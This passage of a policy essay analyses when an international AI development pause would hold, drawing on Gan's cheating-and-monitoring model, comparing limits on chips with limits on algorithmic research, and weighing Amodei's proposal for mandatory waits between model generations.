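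| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Value of pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race once pausing is worth less than 1.0, which happens when the window falls below 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that length at month 18.9. The inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would agree to pay them.

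Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. The example ends there because so little of the planned three-year pause remains. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement holds only to month 10.9.

The two countries can also promise to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk during a three-year pause by 32%. If the 10% chance of catastrophe falls by the same proportion, to 6.8%, obeying becomes more valuable, so cheating is relatively less tempting and the agreement holds until month 25.5. This term seems promising for negotiators because it gives both sides a reason to stay in the agreement besides the fear of being caught.

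Plan A's pause would last 60 months, far longer than any of these dates.

### How much to believe the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost to illustrate the argument, and states that they are not estimates. The six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan inferred diffusion's 81% share of the follower's initial progress from those two numbers rather than measuring it. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of when a treaty would fail.

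Gan's finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the date. In every case Gan tries where the countries have any time to respond, the window is shorter after two years than at the start. It shrinks fastest for closely matched rivals, because a country that relies on its own research benefits more from new chips. A follower with as much computing as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and at the basic monitoring cost the two countries could never agree.

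Gan's model is more pessimistic than it looks because it treats the leader as having lost as soon as the follower passes the point where the leader stopped. In the simulation, a leader that waits out the full three years while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, because its research is so much faster. The date when the follower passes the leader's stopping point matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack. People who worry about misuse have this case in mind, but it is still an assumption.

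Another assumption, that the capability gap stays fixed while both countries obey the pause, makes the analysis too optimistic. A real follower could steal the leader's methods for two years without training anything, and then use them all at once.

Deterring secret projects also takes less monitoring than reliably stopping them. With a 32% chance of timely discovery, 68% of attempts would succeed. Keeping that share below 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. Two governments that respond to incentives might accept the lower level of monitoring, but it offers little protection against a government that misjudges its chances or a group that doesn't mind being caught.

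### Should a pause limit chips or research?

Plan A lets the supply of computing grow but heavily limits algorithmic research, because a secret project can copy algorithms but not chips. This is nearly the opposite of limiting chips, the obvious remedy if growth in computing is what shortens the response window.

Plan A and Gan seem to contradict each other because they assume different kinds of cheating. In Plan A, the secret project has only the chips that a government hid before the agreement began, so it falls further behind as the legal stock grows. In Gan's model, the cheater's computing power keeps growing throughout the pause, which fits a government that suddenly takes over its own declared data centres or one that keeps adding to a hidden stock.

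The table shows how much each kind of cheat would gain over a two-year pause. Each gain is the growth in the cheat's chips multiplied by the improvement in methods. This assumes that chips double every six months, that methods improve sixfold a year, that the cheat can use the improved methods, and that any limit works perfectly.

| What the pause limits | Cheat uses chips hidden at the start | Cheat takes over its own declared chips |
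|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 36 times | 576 times |
| Training runs and chip production | 36 times | 36 times |
| Training runs and algorithmic research | No change | 16 times |
| All three | No change | No change |

The planners are right about hidden chips, because limiting research protects against them far better than limiting chip production does. But if a government takes over its own data centres, Gan is right that growth in computing power is dangerous even if methods don't improve. The second row is probably too high, because researchers with a fixed number of chips could test fewer ideas.

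No limit would work perfectly in practice, but the planners have chosen to limit methods, which is harder to enforce than limiting computing. Inspectors can count new chips, but a secret project can rediscover the methods that legal developers have agreed not to use. One of the planners acknowledges that a version of the plan based mainly on limiting computing would be easier to enforce.

Gan's experiments partly support the planners. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3 months. This suggests that guarding methods deserves at least as much attention as guarding chips, though the comparison doesn't include what either measure would cost or whether a government could achieve it.

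Letting chips accumulate also recreates the overhang. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, has criticised Plan A for piling up "dry tinder", meaning chips that developers could quickly use to build more powerful AI if the rules broke down. If the stock grew 2.25 times a year, the rate in the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast, it would be about 58 times as large after five years. If the agreement then collapsed, as the planners admit it might, the open race that followed would matter much more than a secret project with old chips.

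People who prefer to limit chips therefore assume that a treaty might break, and that a government could use its declared data centres to violate it. The planners assume that inspectors will keep control of those data centres and that a rule against research will mostly hold. I think the first two assumptions are safer for a treaty between rivals. But limiting chips alone lets methods keep improving, and after a few years even a small hidden stock of chips could be enough for a secret project.

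### Which pauses shorten the window

Suppose a dangerous model takes 30,000 H100 chips to build today, and a hostile government could gather 3,000 without anyone noticing. If better methods cut the number of chips needed sixfold each year, the government could build the model in secret after about 1.3 years. If good defences take three years to develop, that would be about 1.7 years before they were ready.

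If a pause slows the improvement in methods to twofold a year, a secret project becomes affordable after 3.3 years. If work on defences continues on schedule, they are ready before then and the window never opens. But if the pause also delays the defences until year 5, the window lasts 1.7 years, the same as without a pause. The worst version of a pause stops only the large legal training runs. Methods then keep improving as before, so a secret project is affordable after 1.3 years, and if the defences slip to year 5, the window lasts 3.7 years.

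A pause could delay some kinds of defence more than others. Inspectors can search for hidden chips, companies can improve their security, and engineers can make protective equipment against pathogens, all without better AI. But defenders who use AI to find flaws in software might have benefited from the next model, and a pause would make them wait for it. Governments might also lose interest in defences once the pause made the danger seem less urgent.

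Plan A also treats secret projects as a much greater concern if the pause begins after AI has taken over most of the work of AI research, because a hidden project would then start with systems that could do that research themselves. It favors starting the pause at least a year before AI can do a programmer's work on AI research, and earlier if possible.

This conflicts with Amodei's point about bacteria. A later pause gives safety researchers better models to study, but it also lets secret projects start from more capable models. A government could ease the conflict by tracing chips and training inspectors before a pause begins.

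### Amodei's short waits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He proposes laws to slow the leading companies instead.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a proposal that would make a company that trained a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A qualified government agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The aim is to prevent AI from building its successors without people involved.

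He would also have regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, and he prefers this to a limit on computing. That makes sense when the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, because a limit on capability does not go out of date as methods improve. But regulators can only test models they know about, so they would still have to count chips to find a secret project.

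Anthropic has started waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and imagined Amodei offering to slow down to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He optimistically assumes that six generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90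 days would total between 12 and 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

Short waits create less of an overhang than a long pause. If chips double every six months, the stock grows by about 40% in 90 days, but to sixteen times its size in two years. Short waits also let researchers learn from each model before the next one arrives, which was the stronger part of Altman's argument.

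A mandatory wait before a company can use a new model to develop its next one does less to address secret projects, because it doesn't necessarily stop the company from selling the model. A foreign developer could learn from the model while its maker was still forbidden to use it for research. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that also delaying the release of American models would be a partial remedy. Chinese companies would then lose about as much time as American ones, because they would have nothing new to copy.

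Amodei relies mainly on other measures against foreign rivals, including export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is so large that fear of authoritarian states is a weak objection even to a full pause. He wants Amodei to say whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the fear of losing to a rival that develops AI openly, but each country would still have to find the others' hidden chips.
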